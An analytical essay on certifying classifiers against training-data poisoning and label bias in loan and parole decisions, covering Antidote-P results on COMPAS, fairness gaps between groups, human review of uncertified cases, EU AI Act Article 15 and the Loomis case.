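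A defender of certificates can reply that sabotage is worse than error. If a neighbour tampers with the records to get a loan applicant refused, the neighbour has wronged her and the lender has failed to guard the records. Some people also face a higher risk of sabotage. A prisoner who testified against a gang, or a borrower in a dispute with a bank employee, may be far more likely to be targeted than the average person.

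These are good reasons to give sabotage extra weight, but not unlimited weight. A creditworthy applicant loses the same loan whether the cause is an attack or an honest error, and the lender owes her reasonable care against both.

The applicant may also be the attacker, as in Hanneke and colleagues' example of the man who buys his own approval. A certificate on a loan approval then protects the lender, and also other borrowers if the lender has little money to lend. A certificate on a parole approval protects the public. A population guarantee gives almost no protection here, since one bought approval barely changes the error rate. Protecting the public may be the best reason to certify parole decisions, because a prisoner has a strong motive to seek release and a wrong release can harm people who had no part in the process.

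### Assurance against tampering, with errors remaining

A certified refusal can still be wrong, because the certificate only assures the applicant that limited tampering with the training data did not cause it. *Certifying Robustness to Programmable Data Bias in Decision Trees* (Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2021) reports 64% accuracy for a decision tree trained on the COMPAS criminal records. If a parole board used this tree, about 36 of every 100 predictions would be wrong without any tampering, even if every prediction could be certified.

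The certificate also doesn't cover other things that could have gone wrong in an applicant's case, such as a mistake in her file or an officer's later decision to overrule the classifier. Some learners certify that a prediction is correct, but they need assumptions about the true rule that a lender can rarely justify.

Rosenfeld accepts that the guarantee is only that a prediction will stay the same. He still prefers it for loans and parole, because the institution can then be sure that "no one could have messed with the training data" to force an outcome. Within the certified radius, this is a real benefit that an accuracy figure cannot provide. How much it helps the applicant depends on how much of her risk of a wrong decision comes from tampering. With an error rate like that of the COMPAS tree, most of that risk probably comes from ordinary mistakes.

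### Biased records that nobody tampered with

Discrimination can corrupt far more labels than any plausible attacker could. Suppose a lender trains its classifier on past officers' decisions, and the officers wrongly refused 800 women. The classifier may learn to refuse similar women, and those refusals could have valid certificates that flipping up to 40 training labels would not change them. Correcting all 800 labels might reverse the refusals, but the certificates don't cover that many changes.

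Rosenfeld suggests a link with fairness, because a classifier cannot be relying heavily on a feature if changing it, within some limit, provably leaves the decision the same. This would help with direct reliance on sex or race, but a classifier could ignore an applicant's sex and still penalise part-time work, which is more common among women.

Meyer and colleagues deal with bias more directly by certifying against it. Users of their tool, Antidote-P, write a *bias model*, which describes how the records may differ from unbiased ones. Records may be missing, mislabelled or wrongly included. Users can combine these problems and limit each to one group, for example by specifying that up to 1% of the women in a staff file may have received unfairly negative evaluations.

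Antidote-P extends the tool that Drews and colleagues built for forged records to the other changes a bias model can describe. In the earlier example of nine past loans, seven were repaid. The true repaid share is between 7/11 and 9/11 if up to two loans are missing from the group, and between 5/9 and 1 if up to two labels are wrong. All these shares are above half, so the prediction stays "repay". The tool repeats the calculation for every question the tree might have used, and issues a certificate only if they all lead to the same prediction.

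Assuming that the bias affects only one group narrows the range of possible results. In an example about hiring, four of the five past candidates who scored above 3 on a test got the job. If any one label could be wrong, the share who should have got it is between 60% and 100%. If the only possible error is the unfair rejection of a Black candidate, the share is between 80% and 100%.

Meyer and colleagues tested the tool on three datasets about people. The table shows the share of test predictions the tool could certify when a given percentage of the training labels might be wrong.

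| Data | Training records | Accuracy of tree | 0.1% wrong | 0.2% | 0.4% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug Consumption | 1,262 | 76% | 94.5% | 94.5% | 92.1% | 7.1% |
| COMPAS | 4,629 | 64% | 71.5% | 47.8% | 20.6% | 3.0% |
| Adult Income | 32,561 | 83% | 72.9% | 70.2% | 34.8% | ran out of memory |

The share of predictions that can be certified falls quickly as the number of possible label errors grows. On COMPAS, the tool could certify only a fifth of predictions against errors in 0.4% of the labels, or about 18 labels. The share rose to 50.5% when Meyer and colleagues assumed that only labels recording that a Black person had reoffended could be wrong.

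Some of the missing certificates may be due to the tool's approximations. For linear models, the same three researchers have an exact method, so approximation cannot explain missing certificates there. *The Dataset Multiplicity Problem* applies this method to income records and finds that 49.3% of predictions could change if 1% of the labels were wrong.

A certificate against bias depends on a correct description of the bias. If an institution allows for 20 wrong labels but discrimination corrupted 500, the proof is still valid but doesn't cover the institution's data.

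### Who pays when nobody attacks

On the digits, the defence led to about six times as many errors, and those errors would happen every day, with or without an attacker. The best argument for accepting this loss of accuracy is that the extra errors fall on nobody in particular, whereas an attacker picks a victim. An institution might reasonably accept a few more accidental errors to prevent deliberate harm, but a sixfold increase is more than a few.

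It is also impossible to identify beforehand who will suffer these errors, and Rosenfeld and colleagues make the same complaint about population guarantees. The lender could also train an undefended classifier and see where the two disagree, but it wouldn't know which was right about a given applicant. If the lender refuses her, it may never find out, because she never gets the chance to repay. She could be refused a loan because of the defence even if nobody had attacked the data, and neither she nor the lender would know.

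This objection is weaker against newer methods. On the digits, bagging loses at most about two points of accuracy and has better certificates at 50 changes. Certifying an ordinary decision tree or least-squares model does not reduce its accuracy. On records about people, though, the certificates tend to be small. On the Bank dataset, Chen and colleagues could individually certify fewer than half of an ensemble's predictions against five inserted or deleted records.

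A lender with no particular reason to expect targeted attacks would probably serve its applicants better by keeping its most accurate model and certifying whatever predictions it can. A parole board that knows people are trying to tamper with its records has more reason to give up several points of accuracy, provided the certificates are large enough to cover what those people could do. Rosenfeld and colleagues' general claim that individual guarantees are superior for decisions like these is too strong without evidence about how often such attacks happen and how many people the certificates cover.

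### Which groups bear the errors and get the certificates

There is little evidence on how classifiers built to resist poisoning affect different groups, but there is reason to expect uneven effects. Suppose 100 of the lender's 10,000 loans went to people in a small community whose finances follow a different pattern from other borrowers'. If the lender splits its data among 25 voters, each is trained on about four of these loans. If it uses 200 voters to get larger certificates, about 60% of the voters are trained on none of them. Those voters would classify people in the community based on the pattern in other borrowers' finances, and might agree with one another. People in the community could then get wrong decisions with large certified radii.

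Label noise could have a similar effect by drowning out the community's pattern.

The most direct evidence on groups comes from Antidote-P, which certifies ordinary decision trees. When 0.4% of the COMPAS labels could be wrong, Meyer and colleagues could certify the predictions for 50.4% of White women, 38.8% of White men and no Black people. They attribute the gap to the data, because the tree's best split separated people who reoffended from those who did not more cleanly among White women than among Black people. When they changed labels at random and retrained the tree, they also found more changed predictions among Black people.

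The COMPAS tree splits on a single feature, so it makes the same prediction for everyone who shares a value of that feature. The tool issued no certificates for Black people, which suggests that it could not rule out a split on race. If so, a few wrong labels might have produced a tree that based its predictions on race alone.

The gap also depends on which labels are in doubt. Meyer and colleagues modelled over-policing by allowing errors only in records of Black people reoffending. With 1.1% of labels in doubt, they could certify 32.9% of White people and no Black people, and this gap persisted up to at least 10.8%. They then modelled under-policing of White people by allowing errors only in records of White people not reoffending. The gap nearly vanished, and Black men had the highest certification rate of any group. They could not tell how much of the over-policing gap came from the data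 and how much from the tool's approximations. On Adult Income the differences were smaller, with Black men about five points below the other groups.

Evidence on smoothing comes mainly from defences against tampering with the input, so it bears only indirectly on poisoning. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) found that stronger smoothing produced larger certified radii but made accuracy more unequal between classes. *To be Robust or to be Fair* (2020) reports that a smoothed classifier for CIFAR-10 photographs had high ordinary and certified error on cats and dogs but low error on cars and ships. An average can therefore hide large differences between classes, but these are classes of object, so the results don't show that smoothing would disadvantage a particular group of borrowers.

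Researchers have proposed ways to measure and limit such differences, again for input tampering. *Fairness Through Robustness* (2020) uses certified radii to compare how robust a model is for different groups. *Principal Eigenvalue Regularization for Improved Worst-Class Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2025) gives what it describes as the first bound on a smoothed classifier's error for its worst class. A similar bound for poisoning would limit the error for the worst-served group, which neither an average over everyone nor a set of individual radii does.

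Even if every applicant has a certificate, they don't all have the same protection. *Individual Fairness Revisited* (2020) contrasts certified radii, which depend on the input, with individual fairness, which places the same requirement on every input. An institution that wanted to treat applicants equally would have to set a minimum radius and decide what to do about anyone whose radius is smaller.

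### People without a useful certificate

Human review is the obvious answer for people below the minimum. *The Dataset Multiplicity Problem* suggests that an institution could use robust predictions with more confidence or less oversight, and should be more cautious about the others. A reviewer probably could not detect poisoning from an applicant's file, because the false records belong to other people. Review still helps because the reviewer makes a separate decision, which the attacker hasn't influenced unless the reviewer just follows the classifier.

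The number of reviews could be very large. In *Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court cites guidance that corrections staff should be expected to overrule a risk score in about 10% of cases. If a parole board reviewed every case in which Antidote-P could not certify the COMPAS tree against 0.2% wrong labels, or about nine records, it would review 52% of cases. At 0.4%, it would review every Black person and about half of the White women. Review might help these people if it were careful and fast, but it might also mean longer waits and more intrusive questions for one racial group.

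If certified decisions received less oversight, a wrong decision with a large radius would get the least attention. Institutions would therefore still need to check some certified cases.

An automatic rule for uncertified cases could be exploited by poisoning the data. If the lender approved everyone whose refusal it couldn't certify, an applicant could get a loan by poisoning the data just enough that his refusal could no longer be certified, which takes fewer changes than reversing the decision. If it refused everyone whose approval it couldn't certify, a hostile neighbour could get an applicant refused in the same way.

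It would be more promising to train both a certified and an undefended classifier, and send a case to reviewers when the two disagree. With only two possible answers, they disagree when exactly one of them is wrong. On the digits, when nobody attacks, they would disagree on between 100 and 138 of the 2,163 images, or about 5–6%. If the reviewers decided all of these correctly, at most 19 errors would remain, the same number the undefended classifier makes alone.

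If someone's certified prediction was correct, an attack within the budget could not make this arrangement automatically issue them a wrong decision. The certified classifier would still give the right answer, so the attacker could at most make the two classifiers disagree and force a review. The classifiers would probably disagree much more often about loans than about digits, and reviewers also make mistakes. Still, this arrangement would preserve much of the protection while sparing applicants most of the extra errors.

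### What a published radius would let someone contest

Suppose the lender tells a refused applicant that her decision has a certified radius of 40 label flips. She could ask why the lender believes that at most 40 labels are false, and an audit would be one good answer. If the lender had checked about 700 of its 10,000 loans, chosen at random, and found no false labels, it could be about 95% confident that at most 40 were false. This assumes the auditors can recognise a false label, for example by comparing it with bank statements.

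If an applicant who was refused a loan learned that a dishonest clerk had changed 60 of the training labels, the lender could no longer answer her complaint with the certificate. She could ask the lender to correct the labels and retrain the model, which would show whether the false labels had caused her refusal.

A radius of zero would be a reason to ask for review, but not evidence of tampering. For a linear model, the exact method in *The Dataset Multiplicity Problem* also identifies which labels would have to change to reverse the decision. The lender could check those labels first. If they were genuine, it could exclude them from the possible changes and recalculate the radius, which would stay the same or grow. An outside auditor would have to check the labels on the applicant's behalf, since the lender could not reasonably show her other people's loan records.

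Publishing radii could also hurt applicants. A lender might present "certified" refusals as if it had proved them correct, or dismiss an appeal because the decision was stable. The radius would not help an applicant show that the lender had her income wrong or that its rule was unfair, and those may be the more common complaints.

### The law in Europe and Wisconsin

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Providers must declare a system's accuracy in its instructions for use and, "where appropriate", take measures against attacks, including data poisoning (European Commission, *Article 15*). The article does not require individual certificates or specify how much accuracy a provider may give up for protection. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and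 Finck, 2025) identifies legal difficulties and shortcomings in these provisions.

The high-risk uses in Annex III of the Act include creditworthiness assessments and some assessments of whether people will reoffend. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) applies Article 15 to these uses from 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then are covered only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems had appeared by then, on quality management.

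*Loomis* concerned a prison sentence. The trial judge had ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and risk assessments that included a score from COMPAS, a commercial tool. Loomis argued that the score described a group and so denied him an individual sentence. The Wisconsin Supreme Court agreed that such scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, "not a particular high-risk individual", but allowed judges to consider them alongside other evidence. A score cannot be the deciding factor in whether someone can safely stay in the community. The judge must give independent reasons for the sentence, and the report containing the score must include written warnings about the score's limits. *Criminal Law Recent Case* (2017) recounts that Justice Abrahamson agreed with the result but wanted judges to put more on the record about the tool's strengths, weaknesses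 and relevance to the individual.

A poisoning certificate would not have answered Loomis's objection that his score was based on group data, because that would be true however stable the score was. It might have helped with his other complaint, that he could not verify the score because the company kept its method secret. The court replied that he could check the 21 questions and answers about his own criminal history. Checking those answers would not protect a defendant against poisoned training data, because the false entries would be in other people's records.
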